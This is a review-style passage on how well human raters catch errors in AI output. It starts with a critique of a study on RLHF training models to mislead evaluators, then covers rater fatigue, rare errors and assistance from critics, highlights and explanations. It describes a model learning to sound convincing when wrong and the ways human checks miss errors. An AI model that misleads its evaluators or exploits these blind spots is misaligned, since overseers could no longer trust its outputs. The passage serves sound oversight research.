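Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who wrote *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), originally wanted to build on the experiment. When they reran the training, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, so they went through the code to find out why.

The reward model received the question, the options and the argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The model in training was given only the beginning of the story, cut off at about 480 tokens. When the critics asked GPT-4o whether these shortened stories contained enough information to answer the questions, it answered no for about 86% to 88% of them. Without that information, a model can't learn to be right more often, so its main way to get more reward is to sound more convincing.

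The critics then reran the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, giving both models the full story. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed around 50%. When they kept the newer model but withheld the full story, accuracy stayed close to guessing. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy.

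Even in that last run, accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in their rerun of the original setup. Switching models or adding reasoning may have contributed to this difference. Chandna and colleagues had the computing budget for only a few runs and didn't retest the version with the task-specific reward model. They also didn't repeat the human study. A model can become more accurate overall and still be more persuasive when it is wrong, so we don't know whether people would approve more wrong answers from the model that was given the full story.

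The critics say the original paper never mentions these limits. That isn't quite fair in the case of the reward model, because an appendix table lists the model's inputs and the passage isn't among them. But few readers would have noticed this, and the main text presents the training as ordinary practice.

In their reply to the critique, the original authors said they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because it was supposed to imitate real people with little time, who can't check a long article against every answer. They also argued that popular training software often cuts off long texts, and that while the leading labs may have enough computing power to train on long documents, many other companies don't. They still regard the misleading behaviour as unintended, but accept that people may disagree about where to draw that line.

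The point about limited time is partly convincing, because the evaluators could have read only a little of the passage. But they could at least search it, whereas the reward model had no passage to search. The defence of the shortened stories is weaker, because a company that can't fit a document into training would do better to choose shorter documents than to train a model on questions it can't answer.

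The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It supports the narrower claim that training can do this when the model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it. Developers could still create those conditions by accident, for example by rewarding answers about long reports that nobody has time to read.

The critique doesn't affect the human results from before RLHF. In those results, evaluators with the passage on screen gave wrong verdicts more than 40% of the time and approved 41% to 47% of the wrong answers. The arguments they read came from a small model that sometimes contradicted itself. The results from after RLHF are still valid measurements of how people responded to those particular arguments, however unusual the training that produced the arguments.

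The human study can't show how much the arguments hurt accuracy before RLHF, because nobody answered the questions without seeing an argument. It also had no group with more time. The gold labels came from three to five people per question who had no time limit, so careful readers can usually work out the answer. But those readers weren't shown an argument for a wrong answer.

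## How much do inattention, rare errors and fatigue matter?

Wen and colleagues' evaluators had time to read only a small part of each passage, but raters also miss errors when they have plenty of time. Several different problems can look like carelessness. A rater may never look at the relevant part of the source, or may look at it without noticing the problem. They may expect the claim to be right, and so stop searching early or need stronger evidence before they object. Or they may check well at first and get worse as the session goes on.

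| Cause | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Not looking | Logs or eye tracking show that the rater never reached the passage, and even blatant errors get through |
| Looking without noticing | The rater reached the passage and still accepted the claim, although they catch blatant errors |
| Expecting no error | The same rater misses more of the same errors when fewer claims are wrong, and raises fewer false alarms |
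| Declining over time | The rater misses more errors late in a session than early, with the claims in random order |

The causes overlap, since a rater who expects no errors will probably check less carefully, but they need different remedies. For example, a rest break won't help a rater who never opens the source, and requiring raters to open it won't help those who read it and still miss the error.

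### Checking numbers by eye

Data entry is a useful test because it involves no persuasive prose and very little interpretation. In *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking* (Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues, 2011), 38 students looked for planted errors in a spreadsheet of 680 entries from paper forms. The first group compared the paper and the screen by eye. The second retyped every entry, and the computer highlighted any mismatches. The third followed the entries on screen while someone read the paper forms aloud.

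| Method | Students | Average errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Typing everything again (double entry) | 19 | 0.47 |
| Listening to the forms read aloud | 7 | 1.14 |
| Comparing by eye | 12 | 12.42 |

Students who compared by eye left about 26 times as many errors as those who retyped everything. The abstract gives the figure as 14, which doesn't match the poster's results. We can't turn these figures into miss rates because the researchers don't say how many errors they planted.

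Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, had 195 students enter 30 data sheets. Those who checked their entries by eye ended up with about 31 times as many errors as those who used double entry, and didn't do significantly better than students who typed the data once and never checked it. Checking by eye can't have helped much, though this doesn't prove that it's useless. The remaining errors were large enough to give two-thirds of the students who checked by eye a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a common measure of a questionnaire's reliability.

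Double entry both makes people read every value on the paper and leaves the comparison to a computer. These experiments therefore can't show whether the students who checked by eye skipped entries or looked at them without noticing the mismatch.

Reading aloud might separate the two, because the checker goes through every entry but still has to make the comparison. The students who did this left few errors, but there were only seven of them, and their advantage over checking by eye wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a larger experiment, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) gave 412 students data sheets with planted errors. *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* reports that double entry was again the most accurate method, though slow. Students who read the data aloud to themselves did better than those who checked by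 eye, but only on one type of data. Taking the comparison away from people seems to help more reliably than making them attend to each entry.

Raters could answer questions from the source before they see the summary, in place of the second typing used in data entry. For the Ellerby notice, a form might ask who can use the ferry. A rater who had just typed "pedestrians and cyclists" would be unlikely to accept a summary that adds cars, and software could flag the mismatch if they did. This is an extrapolation from data entry, and the method would work better for names and numbers than for a missing "expects". It also wouldn't catch a detail that the model invented unless someone thought to ask about it.

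### Looking without noticing

Eye tracking can show whether a person looked in the right place. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, more than a third of the cancers that radiologists miss are in areas they never looked at. They looked at the rest but either didn't notice the cancer or decided it was harmless. So telling people to look at everything wouldn't prevent every miss, even if they could do it. Pointing out the areas they have skipped doesn't seem to help either. In a study described by Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people who were shown which parts of a display they hadn't looked at yet didn't search more thoroughly or find more of the rare targets.

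People can overlook something large when they are looking for something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a picture of a gorilla in a fingerprint and asked professional analysts and novices to judge whether prints matched. The analysts were more likely than the novices to miss a large gorilla. Robson and Tangen don't consider this a flaw, because the gorilla was almost irrelevant to the match, and part of the analysts' skill is ignoring such details.

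That makes the gorilla more like a kind of error the instructions don't mention than like a false claim, which a rater is supposed to find. For example, a rater told to verify the figures in a financial summary may check each one and miss that the summary names the wrong company.

Experts can miss large errors even when their only task is to judge the model's output. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts detected 29% of the planted two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors, and 55% of the four-point errors. Teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion, so the experts may have agreed with some of the altered ratings. But if they had only struggled to spot small differences, they should have caught nearly all the four-point errors.

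### Why do people miss rare errors?

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when 1% of the bags did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading explanation, in which two thresholds shift when targets are rare. People need more evidence before calling something a target, and they give up searching sooner. Their ability to tell a target from a harmless object stays about the same, so they usually raise fewer false alarms as well.

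Some misses may be simple slips. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how people who nearly always give the same answer can start pressing the button for it out of habit, and so press it too soon when a target does appear. A rater who clicks "supported" 50 times in a row could do the same, and a back button might let them correct some of those errors.

Professionals miss rare targets too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session, where half the cases had cancer. The trade-press report *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* gives the miss rates as 30% in normal work and 12% in the session. Rarity may not explain the whole gap. Recalling a healthy woman has consequences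 in a clinic but not in an experiment, which could also have made the radiologists more willing to flag a case in the session.

People can also miss a rare type of target in a search where other types are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A rater who regularly catches wrong dates may therefore overlook an invented quotation if the model rarely invents them.

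### Does a better model make its errors harder to catch?

Signal detection theory gives a reason to expect this. Suppose a rater wants to give as many correct verdicts as possible. If *p* is the prevalence of errors, the best threshold for objecting is

t = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

measured in standard deviations above the average suspicion that a correct claim arouses. The second term grows as errors become rarer. The table shows the results per 1,000 claims for a rater with a d′ of 1.8, about the same as the lenient and strict raters in the earlier example.

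| Claims that are wrong | Errors caught | Errors missed | Miss rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 408 | 92 | 18% | 92 |
| 100 | 37 | 63 | 63% | 15 |
| 20 | 2 | 18 | 90% | 1 |

This rater isn't being lazy, and is equally good at telling errors from correct claims in every row. When only 20 claims in 1,000 are wrong, most objections would be mistaken unless the rater objected only in the most blatant cases. That high threshold is best only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is worse, the best threshold is lower.

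The better model still leaves fewer errors after checking, 18 instead of 92, but the checking now removes only 2 of its 20 errors, so the developer is paying for very little. Real people usually shift less than the rater in this calculation. Wolfe and colleagues' participants missed 30% of targets when only 1% of bags contained one, far fewer than this rater would miss by the same calculation.

The miss rate can also rise because a model stops making easy errors, regardless of what raters expect. Suppose a model makes six easy errors, of which raters miss 10%, and four hard ones, of which they miss 60%. The overall miss rate is 30%. If the next version makes only the four hard errors, the rate doubles to 60% even though the raters haven't changed.

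All of this is an inference from other kinds of searching. No experiment seems to have varied how often a model's claims are wrong and measured how many errors raters miss. The closest evidence is Beck and colleagues' experiment, where the accuracy of the first three suggestions made little difference to how participants treated later ones. However, three suggestions may be too few to change what someone expects.

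The best argument against the inference is that raters rarely learn whether they were right. In several of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, people missed rare targets more often only when they received feedback. Without feedback, people in some experiments did the opposite and widened the category as clear examples became scarce. A rater who sees few real errors might then start objecting to trivial ones.

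But people can also learn in other ways that errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students judged whether white blood cells in images were cancerous. The students had feedback during practice but not in the main experiment, where they were told what share of the cells was cancerous. When that share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. Raters who have used a good chatbot for months may also expect errors to be rare, even if nobody tells them the error rate.

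### Putting known errors into the work

If raters miss errors because they expect too few, a developer could add some. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. In one version, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with a T through the task or put a block of extra displays in the middle. After each extra display, they told students whether it had contained a T. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, so the students weren't just reporting a T more often whether or not one was there.

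In a second experiment, the students looked for either a T or an O. The extra displays helped most with whichever letter appeared in them more often. This suggests that the planted errors should resemble the model's real ones. If every planted error is a wrong date, raters may get better at finding wrong dates but no better at noticing that the model dropped the word "expects".

Epping and colleagues tested a similar idea on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests. They had 290 participants look at blood cells, one-third of which were known-answer items with feedback. Either 20% or 50% of the known-answer items were cancerous, depending on the version. Of the remaining cells, 20% were cancerous in both versions. Using 50% instead of 20% for the known-answer items therefore raised the overall share of cancerous cells from 20% to 30%.

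When 20% of the known-answer items were cancerous, participants missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. When 50% were cancerous, they missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. Unlike the improvement with the letters, this looks like a lower threshold for calling a cell cancerous. The change is worthwhile if a miss is much worse than a false alarm, but someone has to deal with the extra false alarms.

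### Do people get worse over a session?

Research on this question began with radar operators in the Second World War, who became worse at detecting aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. Mackworth then had air force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. They also got worse after about half an hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

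If readers of mammograms get worse in the same way, the women whose scans come last in a batch will have the worst chance of an early diagnosis. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, usually in the same order. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested a remedy in which the second reader went through the batch backwards, so that the two readers would not both reach the same scans late.

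The trial covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers at 46 screening centres. A computer randomly assigned the two readers of each batch to read it in the same order or in opposite orders. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders were opposite and 0.87% when they were the same. The researchers had hoped that opposite orders would find one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points, but the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.04 points. At most centres the second reader could see the first reader's decision, but the result was no different at the 16 centres where the second reader couldn't.

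This result alone could mean either that readers don't get worse or that reversing the order doesn't help when they do. But an individual reader's chance of finding a cancer was almost identical for the first and the 40th case. Readers did call fewer women back for more tests as they went on, with the rate falling from 6.4% to 4.6% over the 40 cases.

A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for a decline to show. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) therefore used the trial's data to follow readers through as many as 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. It also counted cancers detected within three years of the screening. Readers found the same share of cancers late in a session as early on. They worked faster and called back fewer women, 3.2% at the 200th case compared with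 4.7% at the start.

The researchers think the readers' threshold for calling women back rose. English readers call back many women with only slight signs of cancer, so they could require stronger evidence without missing many cancers. A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists found a similar fall in false alarms over the first 100 cases, but the number of cancers detected also fell, by about 5%. The same shift may cause more misses if readers begin with a higher threshold. By that logic, a long session would increase misses more for a lenient rater, who seldom objects, than for a strict one.

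These findings may only partly apply to people checking a model's output. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a mammogram stays in view until the reader moves on, whereas the signals in classic vigilance experiments vanish after a moment. A summary stays in view too, so in that respect checking one is like reading a mammogram. But the readers in the trial were trained specialists who chose their own pace and breaks, and they knew that a missed cancer could kill someone. A crowdworker checking dull summaries for four hours may well get worse as the shift goes on.

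A developer can test for fatigue by placing known-answer items at random points in the work and comparing early misses and false alarms with late ones. The comparison should follow the same people through sessions of similar length. Otherwise, if careless raters quit early, the late results will look good only because the better raters remain.

### Pay and time

Suppose a platform pays $0.50 per claim. A rater who spends four minutes on each claim, about the pace of Seo and colleagues' reviewers, would earn $7.50 an hour. A rater who skims each claim in one minute would earn $30 an hour. Any fixed price per claim rewards speed unless the platform also measures accuracy.

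Raters who are paid per claim or given a time limit are especially likely to miss invented details, because they have to search the whole source to rule one out. Making raters do extra work when they object has a similar effect. Beck and colleagues' participants rejected fewer suggestions, right or wrong, when they had to type in a correction for each one they rejected.

Paying for accuracy removes some of the reason to rush, but the DiagnosUs contests suggest that it isn't enough to stop people from missing rare items. Participants had no time limit, and their prizes depended only on how well they did on the known-answer items. First place earned $30, and everyone below 12th earned nothing. Participants still missed more than a third of the cancerous cells when these were rare among both the known-answer items and the others. Some may have given up once a prize was out of reach, but people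 who chose to enter a contest probably weren't just clicking through.

Paying raters more for catching the errors that matter may work better. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. How often a target appeared still had a stronger effect than the reward. A developer who tried this with raters would also need to penalize false alarms, because otherwise raters could earn the most by objecting to everything.

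### What do attention checks catch?

An attention check is an item that anyone who reads it should get right. In Schmidtová and colleagues' study, one such item praised a Dubai hotel's views over the Hudson River. These checks are good at catching people who aren't looking at all. The Psychonomic Society's *Automatic detection of automatic response generators* advises researchers who run online studies to recruit about 15% more participants than planned, to make up for random clickers and automated form fillers.

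How much inattentive raters change the miss rate depends on what they click. Suppose 85% of raters miss 20% of errors and wrongly flag 5% of correct claims. If the other 15% click at random, the overall miss rate rises only to 24.5%, but the false-alarm rate more than doubles, to about 12%. If they accept everything instead, the miss rate rises to 32%, while the false-alarm rate falls slightly. A developer who watches only for excessive objections would not notice the raters who accept everything, who do more harm to oversight.

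Passing an attention check doesn't show that a rater can catch subtle errors. Someone can notice that a claim puts the Hudson in Dubai and still accept "the past decade" where the source says "nine years". Known-answer items with realistic errors are a better test, but the test needs a lot of them. If the pass mark is three out of five, a rater who misses 40% of such errors will pass 68% of the time. With 20 items and a pass mark of 14, that rater passes only 25% of the time, while one who misses 20% passes 91% of the time.

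The set also needs correct claims, to measure false alarms, but not so many that a rater can pass by accepting everything.

Raters can also paste the source and the claim into a chatbot and copy its verdict. A chatbot would probably pass most attention checks, and its answers would look careful and consistent. The developer would then be paying for human judgment but getting a second machine judge, possibly one prone to the same mistakes as the model that wrote the claim. The "human" labels would agree more often with a machine judge, and the developer might take that as proof that the machine judge works.

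Planting errors that language models often overlook, such as the true but unsupported details in Peisakhovsky and colleagues' tests, could help detect raters who use a chatbot. People miss these errors too, so a single miss wouldn't prove anything. But a rater who catches nearly every other kind of error and repeatedly misses the same ones as a popular chatbot is probably using it.

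## Does help from a second model reduce misses?

A rater who secretly copies a chatbot's verdict is using a second model to check the claim. Developers can also give raters a second model openly, to find the relevant passage, explain an answer or look for errors.

These aids leave the rater with different amounts of work. Take the false claim that the Ellerby ferry carries pedestrians, cyclists and cars:

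| Aid | What the rater might see | What the rater still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | The sentence about the ferry from the notice | Read it and compare it with the claim |
| Highlight | "Ferry", "pedestrians", "cyclists" and "cars" marked in both texts | Check that the marked words mean the same in both |
| Explanation | "A free ferry replaces the bridge during repairs, so the claim is supported." | Notice what the explanation leaves out |
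| Critique | "The ferry doesn't take cars." | Confirm the objection, and look for other errors |
| Verdict | "Supported" | Decide whether to trust it |

If the second model supplies a passage, the rater still has to compare the claim with it. But if it supplies an explanation or a verdict, the model has already made the comparison, so a rater who trusts it will also accept its mistakes. A bad critique is more likely to cause a false alarm than a miss, although a rater might assume there are no errors if the critic doesn't point any out.

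### Passages or an explanation?

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian science agency CSIRO, had 162 US crowdworkers check answers that a model had extracted from three popular-science articles about threatened animals. Each article had five answers, such as the location of the study and its main finding. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had told the model to write plausible wrong answers, such as Alberta for the location of a Scottish study.

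The researchers randomly assigned 54 people to each of three kinds of help. One group could scroll and search the full article. Another saw only the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer. The third saw a model's explanation of the answer but couldn't open the article.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
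| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Time per correct verdict | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |

The explanation group accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only 70% were right. A developer who looked only at accuracy and speed might still choose explanations, because the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

We can estimate each group's miss rate from its accuracy and acceptance. Let *c* be the share of correct answers that the group accepts, and *w* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

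acceptance = 0.7c + 0.3w

accuracy = 0.7c + 0.3(1 − w)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.6w − 0.3, so

w = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

For the explanation group, this is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 60%. Putting *w* back into the first line gives *c*, and the false-alarm rate is 1 − *c*.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated miss rate | 26% | 19% | 60% |
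| Estimated false-alarm rate | 9% | 16% | 2% |

These estimates come from group means and assume that exactly 30% of each group's answers were wrong. In their own analysis of the wrong answers, the researchers also found that the explanation group did significantly worse.

The estimates imply a d′ of about 2.0 for the full article, 1.9 for the paragraphs and 1.8 for the explanation. The groups were therefore about equally good at telling wrong answers from right ones, and the explanation mainly made people less willing to object. (A false-alarm rate near zero makes d′ imprecise, so the small differences mean little.)

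Overall accuracy hides this kind of change, especially when errors are rare. If people had behaved the same way but only 5% of the answers had been wrong, the explanation group would have been right about 95% of the time and the full-article group about 90%. The explanation group would still have missed 60% of the errors.

### Was that a fair test of explanations?

The comparison put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers prompted the explaining model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", even when the answer was wrong. The model sometimes argued against a wrong answer instead, and the researchers kept those explanations. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but participants often got an argument for the answer from the same model that had written it.

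Without the article, participants could catch an error only if the explanation revealed it or the answer seemed implausible. The 60% shows what can happen when people rely on a biased checker without seeing the source. A model that was free to disagree might help much more if people could read the article beside its explanation.

The result for the three paragraphs is more encouraging. People who had them took about 13 seconds less per correct verdict than people with the full article, and don't seem to have missed more errors. They did raise more false alarms, probably on answers that were lists or summaries, which they accepted less often than the full-article group did. Three paragraphs may not contain all the evidence for a list, and these participants may have rejected claims they couldn't find support for, as the workers who checked hotel highlights did.

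The way the software chose paragraphs may also have helped participants catch errors. It searched for the words of the answer, so a wrong answer could bring up paragraphs that had little to do with the question. A participant might then reject the answer because nothing on the screen supported it. That works for an invented location, but an answer with a subtler error would share most of its words with the right passage.

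Irons and colleagues also excluded articles for which participants hadn't opened the help, and replaced participants who repeatedly failed to open it. Their results therefore apply to people who look at the evidence, which users of chatbots with citations rarely do.

### What if people can see both?

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had already tested passages and explanations together. Eighty crowdworkers each judged 20 claims, half of them false. The claims came from a game in which people use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other players, so the false ones weren't errors a model had made.

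Some participants saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, which contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims. Others saw an explanation from ChatGPT, whose verdicts were right 78% of the time. A third group saw both. A fourth saw two explanations, one for the claim and one against it. The last group saw only the claim.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
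|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

People did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help at all. Showing them the passages as well raised their accuracy from 35% to 43%, but this difference could easily be chance, and people who saw only the passages got 54%. The group with both spent 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly more than the group with only passages, so they probably read some of the evidence. Having the source on screen doesn't seem to fully protect people from a bad explanation. But each group had only 16 people, and each person saw only four or five wrong explanations on average.

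When people who had only an explanation overruled a wrong one, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also identifies inconsistencies as a cue that people use to judge an answer. Looking for contradictions is a poor safeguard, because a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate, as Wen and colleagues' model did.

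The same 2025 paper reports that providing sources reduced over-reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on correct ones. Li and Aral found that invented references raised trust as much as valid ones. Both findings can be true, because a source can help only if it is real and someone reads it. The 2025 paper also predicts that junk or broken links would not help.

### Do highlights help people find errors?

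Highlights could save the rater some searching without giving a verdict. In *HoT* ("Highlighted Chain of Thought"), Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models mark the key facts in a question and the matching facts in their answer. The questions were arithmetic problems and reading-comprehension questions with their passages.

In the human experiment, 63 students judged whether answers were right, with the question in view and a two-minute limit. Each student saw either highlighted answers or plain versions made by removing the highlights. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong.

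| | Plain | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 28% | 45% |
| False-alarm rate | 21% | 16% |
| Average time | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |

The increase in misses is better supported than the drop in false alarms. If the published margins are standard deviations between students, and the two groups were about the same size, the increase in misses is around 2.6 times its standard error. The drop in false alarms is less than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

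Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still improve accuracy on real data, because models are usually right. By their figures, highlights improve accuracy whenever fewer than about 25% of answers are wrong. But all of the improvement would come from fewer false alarms. People would miss a larger share of the errors, so highlights would be a poor choice for someone whose job is to find errors.

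These highlights came from the same model that wrote the answer. They can show that a number in the answer appears in the passage, but not that the model used it correctly. A rater who sees "40%" highlighted in both the summary and the source may feel that the claim has been checked, even though one describes a rise *of* 40% and the other a rise *to* 40%. By contrast, the coloured underlines in Xu and colleagues' storytelling assistant marked likely errors as well as apparent support.

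### Do critiques find what people miss?

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked raters to list every fault they could find in summaries of particular aspects of a text, such as a story's setting. Raters had the source text, which was roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long, and were told to read as much as they needed, with no time limit. Some also saw up to eight critiques from a model that looked only for faults.

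For one part of the experiment, people wrote misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Raters missed the intended flaw 73% of the time without critiques and 55% of the time with them.

Raters don't seem to have simply accepted every critique. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of assisted raters' objections valid, close to the 73% for unassisted raters. But assisted raters made more objections, both valid and invalid. The average number of valid objections per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, and someone would have to deal with those. The test used only flawed summaries, so it can't show how often critiques would lead raters to reject a faithful one.

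Even with help, raters missed more than half of the intended flaws. Many of the model's critiques were about what the summary left out, which is a different problem from unsupported claims.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied computer code rather than summaries. They trained a model, CriticGPT, to point out bugs, using code in which people had planted errors. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of 50 minutes on each example, and could run the code and look things up in manuals. CriticGPT still caught many more of the planted bugs than they did.

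People who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than people who worked alone. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own, but reported fewer imaginary or trivial problems. They started from a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments, and they often deleted some but less commonly added new ones. Their main contribution was therefore to reject bad comments.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic objected to an answer, a second reviewer who saw the objection agreed 24% of the time that the critic had found a serious problem. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

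That doesn't mean critiques made reviewers four times as good at spotting errors, because the 24% covers only answers the critic objected to, while the 6% apparently covers "flawless" answers in general. If the critic had objected to a quarter of the answers, the reviewers would have downgraded 6% of the total, the same share as without critiques. The critic would still have been useful for deciding what to review, since reviewers would have had to look at only a quarter as many answers. Some reviewers may also have agreed with a critique because they saw it before making up their own minds.

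Neither study measured what happens when a critic finds nothing. A rater who is used to seeing objections might assume that an answer with no objections is correct, and check it less carefully than they would without a critic.

### Can people handle the cases where a model is unsure?

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had a model judge most claims and passed only the doubtful ones to people. The Google DeepMind researchers used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini chatbot. Raters saw the user's prompt, the chatbot's answer and the sentence to be judged, but had to search the web for evidence. They judged whether the sentence was true, not whether it was faithful to a source.

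The gold label for each sentence was the majority verdict of three people trained in fact-checking. The ordinary raters were crowdworkers without this training, and the AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to search the web and assess each claim.

| Who judged | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Individual raters | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of raters | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with raters judging its low-confidence cases | 89.3% |
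| The same, with raters seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

All the rows with raters except the first use majority votes. Voting helped less than it would have if the raters had made independent mistakes, evidently because they found many of the same sentences hard. Five independent raters who are each right 75.1% of the time would produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. An appendix gives the majority vote's accuracy for the same round as 84.7%, without explaining why this differs from the table, but that is also well below 90%.

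To measure the AI's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and calculated what share of the rest agreed with the most common verdict. The 280 sentences with 62% agreement or less went to people. The AI's verdict was correct for 60.5% of these sentences, and the raters' majority vote was correct for 71.3%.

The improvement in overall accuracy follows from those numbers:

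(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

The gain is small because people judged only about 15% of the sentences. It may also be slightly overstated, since the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they reported results on. But several other cut-offs also beat the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on that exact cut-off.

Routing can't correct mistakes that the AI makes confidently. At 87.7% accuracy, the AI made about 236 mistakes, of which about 111 were among the 280 low-confidence sentences. The other 125 were in sentences that nobody would check. Even if people had judged all 280 perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only 93.5%. These mistakes include misses and false alarms, so we can't calculate a miss rate from them.

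Trained raters made the gold labels, so some of the AI's "mistakes" may be the raters' errors. The AI also learned from demonstrations by other trained fact-checkers. It may have picked up conventions, such as how to treat an opinion, that the gold-label raters shared and the crowdworkers didn't know. That would exaggerate its lead over the crowdworkers.

### Why did evidence help more than verdicts?

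Jain and colleagues tried nine kinds of help, alongside a group that had none. Each group had its own raters, about 72 on average. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences for three of the groups:

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
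| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate based on the other two figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy. The same calculation reproduces the overall figures in the other rows almost exactly.

The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters a lot when the AI was right, but did about as much harm when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations gained less when the AI was right, but did no worse than without help when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that the evidence may still be sound when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. The quotations came word for word from web pages, and a rater who reads them without a verdict has to reach their own conclusion.

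Showing raters the AI's verdicts was especially risky because routing selected the sentences on which the AI was least reliable. The figures in the table imply that reasoning and verdicts would give better overall accuracy than evidence alone only if the AI were right more than about 74% of the time. The AI easily exceeds that rate on sentences where it is confident, but it also does better than the raters on those sentences, so a developer has less reason to ask the raters.

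The advantage of evidence isn't certain. Showing raters the evidence was the only one of the nine kinds of help that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). If none of the nine had an effect, there would still be roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one result that strong. Raters also took longer when they saw the evidence, so some of the benefit may have come from spending more time on each sentence.

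When the AI was wrong, raters who saw only its verdict did slightly worse than unassisted raters, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. It became significant when the researchers added either the AI's confidence or its evidence and reasoning. The AI's confidence was low on all of these sentences, but neither seeing that nor being warned that the AI could be wrong stopped raters from relying too much on its verdict.

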